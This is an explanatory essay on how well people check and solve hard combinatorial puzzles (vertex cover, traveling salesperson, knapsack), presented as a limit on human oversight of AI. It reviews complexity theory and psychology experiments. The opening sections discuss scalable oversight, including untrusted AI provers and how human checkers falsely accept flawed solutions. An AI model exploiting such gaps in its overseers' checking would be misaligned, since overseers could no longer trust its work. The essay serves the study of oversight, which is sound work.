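# Human skill at checking and solving hard combinatorial problems as a limit on oversight

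## What it takes to check a solution to a hard puzzle

Much of the human supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of checking its work. An AI system writes a program, plans a set of deliveries or proves a theorem, and a person reviews the result and accepts it or sends it back. This supervision is only as good as people's ability to check the work, including work they could not have produced themselves.

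In a combinatorial puzzle, the solver chooses, orders or groups items from a finite list under fixed rules. The traveling salesperson problem (TSP) asks for the shortest closed tour through a set of points, and the knapsack problem asks for the items with the highest total value that stay within a weight limit. Whether a tour visits every point can be checked objectively, and "hard" has a mathematical meaning. In *On Evaluating Human Problem Solving of Computationally Hard Problems*, Carruthers and Stege (2013) recommend such puzzles to cognitive scientists, partly because people like them (Sudoku and Minesweeper are among their examples) and do surprisingly well on some of them. They also warn that the way an experimenter presents a puzzle can affect the result.

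### Scalable oversight

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of overseeing AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills needed for a given job. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai et al., 2026), a theoretical paper, describes a weak "verifier", who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and a powerful "prover" that the verifier has no reason to trust. In one example, an AI model reads hundreds of pages of company records and gives a yes or no answer for each law the company may have broken. An expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but then using the AI would save no work.

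The volume of work to check is already a problem, apart from the skill needed to check it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the amount of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

Most proposals for scalable oversight assume that discrimination is easier than generation, i.e. that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than producing a good one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this a central hypothesis in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The alignment researcher Jan Leike presented it as a general principle in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike observed that code reviewers often miss bugs, but that confirming a bug is much easier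 than finding it if somebody points to the line and names an input on which it fails. Leike allowed for exceptions (signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature) and offered the relation between two classes of problems, P and NP, as the classic illustration from computer science. Whether that relation supports any claim about people is disputed, but the definitions of the two classes are exact, and a small example can illustrate them.

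### The pentagon

A pentagon has five points, A to E, joined in a ring by five links: AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link, and the puzzle is to find the smallest such set. If the links were corridors and the points were junctions, the puzzle would be to find the fewest guards who can watch every corridor. The vertex cover problem is the family of all such puzzles, on networks of every shape and size, and the pentagon is one *instance* of it.

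Computer scientists work with three versions of such a problem. The decision version is the yes-or-no question of whether the pentagon has a cover of at most three corners. The search version is to find such a cover, and the optimization version is to find the smallest possible cover.

For a solver, the decision and optimization versions are close in difficulty. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that anyone who has the optimum can answer the decision question by comparing the optimum with the threshold, so the optimization version is at least as hard as the decision version. Conversely, a solver with a machine that instantly answers decision questions can use it to find the optimum. Asked whether one, two or three corners can cover the pentagon, the machine answers no, no and yes, so the smallest cover has three. To find one, the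 solver puts A in the cover, strikes out the two links that A touches, and asks whether two corners can cover the remaining links BC, CD and DE. The answer is yes. (After a "no", the solver would have tried a different corner.) The solver then adds B, which covers BC, and asks whether a single corner can cover CD and DE. The answer is yes again, and that corner is D, so a few yes-or-no answers are enough to find the optimal solution {A, B, D}.

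A checker only has to verify a proposed solution. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. For the claim that the pentagon has a cover of at most three corners, the set {A, B, D} is a certificate. The checker counts three corners and then confirms that each of the five links touches at least one of them: A touches AB and EA, B touches BC, and D touches CD and DE. The result doesn't depend on who found the set, how they found it or what their motives were.

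Two properties make this kind of check attractive for supervising an untrusted system. Kirchner and colleagues call them by their standard names, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that correct solutions exist for the prover to give and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however cunning the prover. A computer that checks all five links has both properties. A person may skip a link, and if that link is the uncovered one, they will approve a wrong solution, which is called a false acceptance.

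In this theory, a method counts as quick if the number of steps it takes on an input of size *n* stays below *kn^c* for some constants *k* and *c*. Problems that a quick method can solve outright make up the class P. The definition limits how the number of steps grows with *n*, but it sets no limit on how long any given check may last. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300. Checking a proposed group is quick by the definition, because it only requires looking up every pair. But 300 people form 44,850 pairs, and a person checking one pair a second without a break would need about twelve and a half hours.

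A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The optimization versions of vertex cover, knapsack and TSP are all NP-hard, and no fast method is known that solves every instance of such problems. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so individual instances can still be easy, such as the pentagon, which anybody can solve in a minute. Bossaerts and colleagues note that for several well-known problems the hardest instances tend to fall in a narrow range of certain measurable features, so two puzzles of the same size may differ enormously in difficulty.

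### Valid, better, best

Suppose an AI system proposes the set {A, B, D} and a person must decide whether to approve it. What the person has to check depends on the claim that comes with the set.

The weakest claim is that the set is *valid*, meaning that it breaks none of the puzzle's constraints. To confirm this, a checker has to look at all five links, because any unchecked link could be one the set misses. Rejecting a set can take only one check. For example, {A, B, C} touches four links but misses DE, so a checker who looks at DE first can reject it immediately.

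A stronger claim is that the set is *better* than some other set. {A, B, D} is better than {A, B, C, D} because both are valid and it has fewer corners. Checking this takes two validity checks and a comparison of sizes. Skipping the validity checks is risky because breaking a constraint is an easy way to get a good score. For example, {A, C} has only two corners, but it is invalid because it leaves DE uncovered.

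In the knapsack problem, the same comparison takes some arithmetic. Bossaerts and colleagues give an instance with ten items and a weight limit of 265. A greedy method, which takes items in descending order of value per unit of weight as long as they fit, packs five items worth 322. Another packing contains three items with weights of 97, 52 and 116 and values of 141, 74 and 160. The weights add up to exactly 265, so the packing is valid, and the values add up to 375, so it beats the greedy one. These sums don't show whether some other packing is worth more.

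That would be part of the strongest claim, that a solution is optimal. The ten-item instance is small enough to check by brute force. It has only 82 packings that leave no room for a further item, and a checker could list them all and find that 375 is the maximum. In the pentagon, one could also try all ten pairs of corners and see that each fails, but counting links is quicker. Each corner touches two links, so two corners touch at most four of the pentagon's five. Therefore no two corners suffice, and {A, B, D} is optimal.

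This argument is as easy to check as the cover itself, but claims of optimality don't generally come with such neat proofs. If four points are all linked to one another, there are six links. Each point touches three of them, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a cover of two points. In fact two points never suffice, because the link between the other two stays uncovered, and the smallest cover has three points. Proving this required noticing a different fact about the network. A large network without any evident pattern may have no such fact to notice, and the fallback is to go through the alternatives. With 100 points, checking that a proposed cover is valid takes at most 4,950 link checks. Showing by enumeration that a cover of 50 points is the smallest would mean ruling out every set of 49, and there are roughly 10^29 of those.

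The trouble arises because the definition of NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. The claim "the smallest cover has three corners" combines a yes, that a cover of three exists, with a no, that a cover of two does not. The cover itself certifies the yes, but nobody knows a general kind of certificate for the no that is both short and quick to check. If one existed for vertex cover, it would exist for the "no" answers of every problem in NP, because each of those problems can be translated into vertex cover. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates exist, but nobody has proved that they don't. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were the same, a computer could quickly work out every "no" without a certificate. Particular instances do have proofs of optimality, some as short as the pentagon's and others so long that only a program can check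 them.

### What theorists know in December 2026

Whether every problem in NP is also in P remains open, even though Anthropic released a proof in November of what Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls the question's algebraic analog. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that, with the Riemann hypothesis proved, P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most people in the field expect that the classes differ. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives the usual reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for fast methods for NP's hardest problems and failed, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Gasarch adds that neither reason is a proof.

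On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that refutes a related conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the model example of a hard problem in NP. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", where every "this" is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments to try, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT still needs exponential time, at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of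 *n* (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated from the paper's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. Even in theory, the result doesn't help with every hard puzzle. Vertex cover can be translated into 3-SAT with one variable for each point and a modest number of extra ones for counting, so in principle it benefits. Translating TSP takes so many extra variables that the gain disappears, and the best known algorithms still take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* points.

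The refutation weakens one of Gasarch's reasons. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the failure of many able people to find a faster method turned out to be poor evidence that none existed. Fortnow points out that those derived results may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports them. The refutation doesn't change the work of checking, because the hypothesis was about the time it takes to *find* an answer. A proposed cover of the pentagon still takes five link checks.

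## How people find short tours by eye

Most psychological research on the TSP uses its visual form, in which people see a scatter of points on paper or a screen and draw the shortest tour they can. Mathematicians call this the Euclidean TSP because the distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16, so nobody can try them all. Yet untrained people draw good tours through twenty points in under a minute.

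### Accuracy and speed

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod tested 45 people on 10-point problems and 20 people on 20-point problems, with a limit of five minutes for each. According to *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000), the average tour was 3.8% longer than the shortest one with 10 points and 6.3% longer with 20. A simple method called nearest neighbor, which goes from each point to the closest one not yet visited, produced tours that averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest on the same problems. At least one person found the shortest tour on each of the six new 10-point problems.

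In *The traveling salesman problem*, Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000) found that their participants spent a roughly constant time per point, so doubling the number of points about doubled the total time. That would be striking for an NP-hard problem, but the evidence was thin because the experiment had only six participants, three of whom were the authors, and no problem had more than 30 points. The authors also worked to a deadline, while the other participants took as long as they liked.

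A larger experiment by Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes*, removed most of these doubts. Forty people each solved twelve problems, ranging from 10 to 120 points in steps of 10, by joining the points with a mouse. They had no time limit and could delete lines. After each problem, the program told them what percentage longer their tour was than the best one a computer had found. Five other people only traced finished tours, so that the researchers could subtract drawing time.

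Total time rose by about 1.7 seconds per point. The fitted line runs from 23 seconds for 10 points to three and a half minutes for 120. Excluding drawing time, the increase was about 1.1 seconds per point. A straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve proportional to *n* ln *n*, which bends upward only slightly. For total time, a curve proportional to *n*^2 was over a billion times less likely. A repetition with 70 new participants gave much the same pattern.

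The tours got worse as the problems grew, until the excess length levelled off at about 11% for problems with more than 70 points. People therefore produce a decent tour in linear time rather than solving the optimization version of the TSP, and they partly choose when to stop. This doesn't conflict with the problem's NP-hardness. Computers can also get within a few percent of the optimum easily. The standard operations research heuristics that MacGregor and Ormerod used for comparison generally need on the order of *n*^3 calculations to get that close. People are unusual in how little searching they seem to do.

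Some of the tours included in these averages were poor. When 103 people solved one 48-point problem, the average tour was about 10% longer than the best that any of them drew, and the worst was 26% longer. MacGregor and colleagues also had eight students solve a 100-point problem, and one student's tour was more than twice as long as the best.

### Following the outline

One explanation of this skill is that people start from the outline of the points. This outline, called the *convex hull*, is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around all the points. A shortest tour always visits the points on the hull in their order around it, with detours to the points inside, so a solver who starts from the hull only has to decide where each inner point goes in the tour.

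*Cheapest insertion* is a rule for making that decision. To put a point *k* between two neighbors *i* and *j*, the solver removes the edge (the straight line) from *i* to *j* and adds edges from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*. This lengthens the tour by *d*(*i*,*k*) + *d*(*k*,*j*) − *d*(*i*,*j*), where *d* is distance, and the solver chooses the insertion that adds the least length.

Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (4,0), (4,3) and (0,3), and a fifth lies inside at (1,1). The hull is the rectangle, with a perimeter of 14. Inserting the inner point into the bottom edge adds √2 + √10 − 4, or about 0.58. The left edge would add √2 + √5 − 3, or about 0.65, and the top and right edges would add 1.84 and 3.77. The rule picks the bottom edge, and the resulting tour of length 14.58 is the shortest possible. Because the inner point is one unit from both the bottom and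 left edges, someone judging by eye could easily choose the left edge, but the mistake would add only half a percent to the tour. Many local misjudgments add little length, which helps explain how people can be wrong so often and still come close to the optimum.

In its standard form, cheapest insertion jumps around the layout, always making the cheapest insertion available anywhere. People mostly draw from one point to the next. MacGregor and colleagues therefore built a model that applies the rule in sequence:

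1. Sketch the hull lightly as a guide, and choose a starting point and a direction at random.
2. Look at the current edge of the outline and find the inner point that would be cheapest to insert there.
3. If that point would fit more cheaply into some other edge, leave it for later and move on to the next edge.
4. Otherwise insert it, treat the new line to it as the current edge, and repeat until the tour is complete.

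(If the starting point lies inside the hull, the model first connects it to the hull.)

A solver who starts at (0,0) and goes up the left side of the rectangle considers (1,1) but sees that inserting it into the bottom edge would add less length to the tour. The solver continues through (0,3), (4,3) and (4,0), then visits (1,1) on the way back to (0,0). With several inner points, each insertion changes the edges available for the next, so different starts can produce different tours. This lets the model imitate the variety of tours that different people draw.

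The model's average tour lengths differed from people's by 1.6% on the 10-point problems and 2.6% on the 20-point problems. On the 48-point problem the averages were nearly identical, at 602 for the model and 606 for people. But the model's worst tours were clearly better than people's worst. MacGregor and colleagues suggest that people misjudge distances, while the model does not. People also seem to be drawn to the outline of the points. On the 48-point problem, 72% of those who marked their starting point had begun on the outline, although only 29% of the points lay there. In an experiment reported in *It looks easy! Heuristics for combinatorial optimization problems* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2006), participants who were free to follow the outline came significantly closer to the optimum.

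Similar lengths are weak evidence that people use this method, because people's tours are nearly optimal and any method that gives nearly optimal tours will match them in length. Tak, Plaisier and van Rooij (2008), in *Some Tours are More Equal than Others*, compared the shapes of the tours instead. On five of six layouts, the model's tours differed substantially and systematically from people's. The model can also close the tour while inner points are still left over, and it must then break lines it has already drawn. That is a poor fit for a model meant to imitate people who work their way around the layout.

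If this account is right and people find the hull with almost no effort, a problem with a fixed number of points should be easier when more of them lie on the hull. Douglas Vickers and three colleagues, who also wrote the 2006 study of solution times, tested this in 2003 and found instead that people's tours got worse with more points on the hull. Tours also got worse when fewer of the possible lines between points crossed one another, which the researchers took as a sign that people begin by linking near neighbors.

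Supporters of the convex-hull account replied with an experiment in which 21 people solved 20-point and 40-point problems with either 5 or 15 inner points. On the 20-point problems, their tours averaged 5.8% above the optimum with 5 inner points and 12.2% with 15. On the 40-point problems, the averages were 5.4% and 8.2%. As the account predicts, the number of inner points had a significant effect and the total number of points did not. The layouts may explain part of the disagreement, because the supporters placed up to 35 points around a rough circle, whereas 40 randomly scattered points typically have only about ten on their hull.

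### Avoiding crossings

In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 tours visited the hull points in order, and only 11 had lines that crossed. MacGregor and colleagues listed these as two findings in favor of their account. Critics pointed out in 2003 that a tour without crossings must visit the hull points in order. If a tour of the rectangle goes straight from (0,0) to the opposite corner, (4,3), the other two corners lie on opposite sides of that line, and the tour has to cross it to visit both. The 449 tours may therefore show only that people avoid crossings.

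The critics argued instead that people avoid crossings because they can see that crossings waste distance. If we ignore the inner point, a tour that uses both diagonals and the two short sides of the rectangle has length 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16. Replacing the diagonals with the long sides shortens it to 14. In the same way, anyone can shorten a tour that crosses itself by replacing the two crossing lines with two that don't cross.

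Crossings are rare. In seven experiments that together produced 1,826 human tours, 117 tours (about 6%) had at least one. Only 45 of those 117 visited the hull points in order, which gives no sign that people follow the hull for its own sake. In 16 of the 117, the person drew a curved detour so that the lines didn't physically meet, so some people may have avoided crossings because they thought the rules forbade them.

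But many tours without crossings are long. When a program generated 100 random crossing-free tours for each of the six 10-point problems from 1996, the average length for each problem was 15% to 21% above the optimum. People's tours averaged less than 4% above it. People must therefore also have some way of choosing among the many tours without crossings.

A simple layout isolates this choice. Nine points form a ring with a tenth point slightly off center inside it, so there are exactly nine crossing-free tours, one for each gap in the ring. Of 52 people, 36 chose one of the two gaps where inserting the tenth point added least to the tour's length. If people only avoided crossings, they would have chosen all nine tours about equally often. Cheapest insertion predicts the preference they showed, allowing for some error in judging distances. MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod (2006), in *A Comparison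 of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions of the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, compared three heuristics with people on paths that don't return to the start, and found that the convex hull fitted people's solutions better overall than nearest neighbor or crossing avoidance.

People seem to avoid a crossing they can see coming one or two moves ahead but miss one that is a dozen moves away. In the experiment with 5 or 15 inner points, 13 tours had crossings, and in 11 of them the crossing came with the last line. On the 20-point problems, however, the crossing had become unavoidable at about the eighth line. Typically, the person had joined up the inner points, reached the hull and turned the wrong way.

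An attractive pattern can also lead people to draw a tour that crosses itself. In one experiment, the points suggested a smooth curve that made a crossing inevitable if followed. Crossings appeared in 37 of 101 tours (37%), far above the usual 6%. The rate was 48% where the layout's outline was inconspicuous and 25% where it stood out more. A milder error is to stay too close to the outline. People's tours leave the outline for the interior fewer times than optimal tours do, and often collect most of the inner points in one long excursion.

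### Grouping the points

According to a third account, people see groups of points before they see a route. Graham and colleagues proposed such a model, which psychologists call a pyramid model after the layers of the visual system. Cells in the lowest layers respond to small parts of an image in fine detail, and cells in higher layers respond to larger parts in less detail.

Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system in solving the traveling salesperson problem*, describe a version in which a program sorts the points into a few clusters, say three, and replaces each cluster with its center. There is only one tour through three centers, so this step takes no search. The program then opens one cluster, splits it into smaller clusters, finds a tour through their centers and tries every way of connecting it to the neighboring parts of the route. It repeats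 this until each cluster is a single point. Each step involves only a few items, which suits the limits of human working memory. Dry and colleagues note that a simplified pyramid method could run in time proportional to *n* ln *n*, one of the two curves that fit human solution times.

*Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem* (Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on individual people. Its 67 student participants saw 40 layouts of 10 to 30 points and drew a loop around each group of points that seemed to belong together. After five minutes of unrelated arithmetic, they solved the same layouts as TSPs, half of them flipped. The researchers then counted how often each tour crossed from one of the solver's own clusters to another. A tour through five clusters has to cross at least five times, once into each cluster. If it crosses exactly five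 times, it visits every point in a cluster before leaving it.

The measure of deviation is (*t* − *c*)/(*n* − *c*), where *t* is the number of passages, *c* the number of clusters and *n* the number of points. With 20 points and five clusters, a tour with eight passages scores 3/15, or 0.2, and a tour that follows the clusters perfectly scores zero. The score was zero on 52% of the problems, and even on layouts where the points were spread evenly, 43% of the tours followed the clusters perfectly. Sashank Varma, one of the paper's authors, repeated the 52% figure in a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, as evidence that people divide a TSP into clusters, solve each as a small TSP and join the results.

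The figure is high compared with that for randomly generated tours, almost none of which followed anybody's clusters. Optimal tours are a better comparison, because random tours are very poor solutions. Marupudi and colleagues found that optimal tours followed people's clusters about as closely as people's own tours did, and more closely on the evenly spread layouts. A solver who came near the optimum by any method would therefore tend to follow the clusters. Participants had also drawn their clusters before their tours, which may have prompted them to follow the clusters.

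The timing of the clicks is better evidence. People took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move to a point in another cluster than to one in the same cluster, after a correction for the longer hand movement. Such a pause is expected if people finish one cluster and then choose the next. The pause is short, though, and Marupudi and colleagues suggest that people may regroup the remaining points as they go instead of sticking to a plan.

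The three accounts are compatible. A person could see groups, go around them roughly in the order of the outline and avoid visible crossings, and no experiment has yet ruled out this combination. People probably rely largely on perception. *The Traveling Eyeball Problem*, a talk on eye movements, describes displays of 5 to 25 points that vanished once a person had looked at them for a tenth of a second. Even without drawing, people moved their eyes along efficient routes through the points. Experience or reasoning also helps. In *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?*, van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues (2006) found that even seven-year-olds drew decent tours, but adults drew better ones.

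In all three accounts, the solver makes a series of local choices without working out the length of the whole tour or comparing it with a bound. They end up with a valid and usually good tour, but no evidence of how good it is.

### Practice with feedback

Most of these experiments gave people one attempt at each problem. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman Problem*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let people try as often as they liked. They ran a two-week online championship for computing students in Santiago, Chile. After each attempt, the program showed how much longer the tour was than the optimum, as a percentage. The 28 finalists drew 6,441 tours for 28 problems, about 230 per finalist.

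Their tours averaged 3.9% above the optimum on the first attempt and 1.2% on the last. Part of this improvement follows from the rules of the contest, since players could move on to the next problem only with a tour within 5% of the optimum. Acuña and Parada analyzed only the 28 of 68 volunteers who managed this on every problem. There was no sign that practice made people better at new problems. First attempts got worse during the contest, but the problems also got harder.

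Acuña and Parada also studied how players revised their tours. They compared each new attempt with the player's best tour so far and noted which edges the player had kept and which they had removed. An edge was good if it appeared in every optimal tour. The *move quality* is the proportion of good edges among those kept minus the proportion among those removed. If a player keeps 16 edges, 12 of them good, and removes 4, one of them good, the move quality is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Changing edges at random would give zero on average. The players averaged 0.38, so they could tell to a useful degree which parts of a tour were wrong, even though the program gave them only a score for the whole tour.

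This ability declined with repetition. Every eight additional attempts at the same problem lowered move quality by up to 3.8%, and the number of attempts mattered far more than the problem's difficulty. Acuña and Parada think that players ran out of ideas and began to change things at random. Players may also fix the most visible mistakes first and be left with the ones they can't see. Players who made more attempts still ended up with better tours, but each further improvement took more and more attempts.

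The score probably helped Acuña and Parada's players a good deal, because it showed them whether a revision was an improvement. People are not very good at comparing tour lengths by eye. In *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (2022), by Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, participants who saw four finished tours of the same points picked the shortest only 47% of the time.

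### When short doesn't look short

In two experiments reported in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006), people were significantly worse at finding long tours through a set of points than short ones. They even did worse than the furthest-neighbor rule, which is to go from each point to the most distant one not yet visited. For short tours, people reliably beat rules of this sort on problems of up to 60 points. This suggests that their skill at finding short tours is not a general talent for optimization, since the points and the possible tours are the same in both tasks.

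The rectangle's longest tour uses both diagonals and the two long sides, for a length of 18. It crosses itself and visits the corners out of order, so a solver will never find it by following the outline or avoiding crossings, the habits that help with short tours. Chronicle and colleagues consider the result consistent with an inherent ability to find short routes. It is also consistent with a lifetime of practice, since people often need a short way around a set of places and hardly ever need a long one.

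Blaser and Wilber (2013), in *A comparison of human performance in figural and navigational versions of the traveling salesman problem*, had people solve nine layouts on paper and in a room-sized version, and found no overall difference in performance. In general, tours got worse as the number of inner points increased. In both versions, however, people could see the distances that made up a tour's length.

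Sajedinia and colleagues broke that connection. They gave 91 students 30 maps with 50 cities each. One group saw only red cities and solved ordinary TSPs. For another group, half the cities were blue, and traveling between cities of different colors counted as twice the distance on the screen. A control group saw the same two colors but could ignore them.

Doubling the cost of trips between cities of different colors makes the map misleading. Suppose a red city and a blue city are 10 centimeters apart, so the direct trip costs 20. If another red city lies on the line between them, 9 centimeters from the first, going through it costs 9 for the red stretch and 2 for the last centimeter, a total of 11. The two routes look identical on the map, but the second costs 45% less. A low-cost tour may also cross itself, so avoiding crossings is no longer a safe rule.

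Tours averaged 12.6% above the optimum for the group with red cities and 12.7% for the control group, so the colors alone did no harm. With the color penalty, the excess rose to 20.7%. A pyramid model that used only the distances on the screen had errors of 14.2% on the ordinary maps and 34.5% with the penalty. The model came close to people on the ordinary maps but did much worse than they did with the penalty, so people must have taken some account of the penalty by a method the model doesn't use. They still did worse than on the ordinary maps.

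In a May 2026 talk, *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson problems*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues also used 30 problems with 50 two-colored cities, where moves between colors counted double. Errors ranged from 3% to 32%, a far wider spread than on ordinary TSPs. Several people followed a simple rule of visiting all the cities of one color and then all the cities of the other, so they changed color only twice. Others changed color more often where it seemed worth the penalty, and one person averaged 22 changes per tour.

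Baradaran and colleagues tried to reproduce this behavior with two pyramid models. One grouped the cities by their position on the screen and considered the color cost only when inserting cities into the tour. It changed color too often and did worse than most people. The other grouped the cities after the researchers had rearranged them in three-dimensional space so that the distances between them approximated the true costs. This model behaved like the people who changed color only twice, and after some tuning it also matched the performance of those who reasoned more about the costs. Once the costs had become distances, grouping nearby cities worked much as it does on an ordinary map. The researchers used a program for this conversion, but the participants had to weigh the color costs in their heads, and some were much better at it than others.

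## How people search when a picture does not help

Doubling the cost of some trips made the map misleading, but people could still see most of what mattered. The knapsack problem has no map, only a set of items that each have a weight and a value. No arrangement of the items on a screen shows which ones belong together, so any skill people have at such puzzles can't come from following an outline or avoiding crossings.

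### High values, few optimal packings

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack instances with 10 to 12 items each. Everyone tried each instance twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. People added or removed items by clicking on squares on a screen. The program kept running totals of weight and value, which spared people most of the arithmetic. It also blocked any item that would exceed the weight limit, so every packing they submitted was valid.

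People found the optimal packing in 37.4% of attempts, but their packings were worth 97.4% of the optimum on average. That average is high partly because almost any full knapsack is worth a good deal. A packing picked at random from those with no room for another item would be worth 85.3% of the optimum on average, so people closed about four-fifths of the gap between a random full packing and the optimum.

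The first figure is not as bad as it sounds. The instances had 1,381 full packings on average, and people tried only about 14 sets of items. Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that random search would have found the optimum about 10% of the time. They also paid people by the value of their packing, so a near miss earned almost as much as the optimum.

Success rates ranged from 74% on the easiest instance to under 3% on the hardest. People came closer to the optimal value on the instances where they found the optimum less often, probably because some instances have many packings of nearly the same value. If every item's value is proportional to its weight, for example, any packing that uses 98% of the weight limit is worth at least 98% of the optimum, but finding the best one may take a long search. A high value is therefore poor evidence that a packing is optimal.

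### Early choices

Suppose the weight limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 7, while items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 5. The *greedy rule*, which picks items in order of value per unit of weight, starts with A because A is worth about 1.17 per unit and the other two are worth 1. That leaves room for only 4 more units, so neither B nor C fits. The greedy packing is worth 7, but B and C together weigh 10 and are worth 10.

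Murawski and Bossaerts found that people tend to start greedily, favoring the items with the highest value per unit of weight in the first few steps of an attempt. This is sensible, but it can produce a packing that is hard to improve. To get from A to the optimum, a solver has to remove A, which drops the value from 7 to 0, and then add B and C, which raises it to 5 and then to 10. Someone who only makes changes that raise the value will never remove A. By contrast, uncrossing two lines in a drawn tour shortens the tour immediately.

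People seldom undid their early choices. When they removed an item that wasn't part of the optimal packing, they had usually added it recently. On average, it had been in the knapsack for 29% of the attempt's moves. When the first full packing differed from the optimum by more items, the submitted packing tended to as well.

Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people forget why they put an item in the knapsack and keep it because they assume they had a good reason. But the clicks don't show what people remembered, and the same pattern would appear if people trusted the greedy order. Evidence from memory tests is mixed. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) found that working memory scores correlated with success at knapsack puzzles. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024), a brain-imaging study, found only a weak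 relation between memory and performance.

On instances that the greedy rule handles badly, people who replaced more items between one full packing and the next found the optimum more often. Murawski and Bossaerts compare this approach to *branch-and-bound*, a type of algorithm that starts with a quick solution and then searches systematically for improvements.

Persistence helped less. The average attempt lasted nearly three minutes, and people spent most of that time searching without any further gain. Longer attempts produced somewhat more valuable packings but were no more likely to reach the optimum. Bowman and her coauthors found a similar pattern when they gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo before a set of eight knapsack puzzles. On two of the three drugs, people spent significantly more time on each puzzle and moved more items in and out. The drugs did not improve people's chances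 of finding the optimum, and the packings were worth slightly less.

People also tried different sets of items. Murawski and Bossaerts counted every set that stays within the weight limit, including those that leave room for more items. The average person visited 3.6% of these sets, and all twenty people together visited 42.1%. If each person had visited a random 3.6%, together they would have covered about 52%, so their searches overlapped only somewhat more than by chance. In every instance, at least one person found the optimum quickly.

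So several people working separately are much more likely to find the optimum than one person is. But even together, the whole group visited fewer than half of the sets, so if they had found no better packing, that would not have proved that none existed. Murawski and Bossaerts also doubt that most of those who found the optimum knew they had.

### What makes a knapsack hard

The greedy rule's mistake in the three-item example is easy to repair. If the solver puts B in first and then applies the rule, A no longer fits but C does, and the resulting packing is optimal. The *Sahni algorithm* makes such repairs systematically. It tries every group of *k* items that fits in the knapsack, fills the remaining space by the greedy rule and keeps the most valuable packing. With *k* = 0, it is the greedy rule.

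The *Sahni-k* of an instance is the smallest *k* for which the algorithm finds the optimum. In the example, *k* = 0 gives a packing worth 7 and *k* = 1 gives the optimal one, worth 10, so Sahni-k is 1. The work grows quickly with *k*. With 12 items, the algorithm has one starting point for *k* = 0, up to 12 for *k* = 1, 66 for *k* = 2 and 495 for *k* = 4.

This measure predicts how well people do. Bossaerts and colleagues report that about 77% of participants found the optimum when Sahni-k was 0, but only about 7% when it was 4. The eight instances ranged from 0 to 4, so each rate rests on very few puzzles. The downward trend is better supported, since an earlier study had found it in 124 people who solved the same instances, and Bowman and her coauthors found it again. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, found the trend in two rhesus monkeys.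 They trained the monkeys to choose among items that stood for amounts of juice, and both did worse when the best choice required considering combinations.

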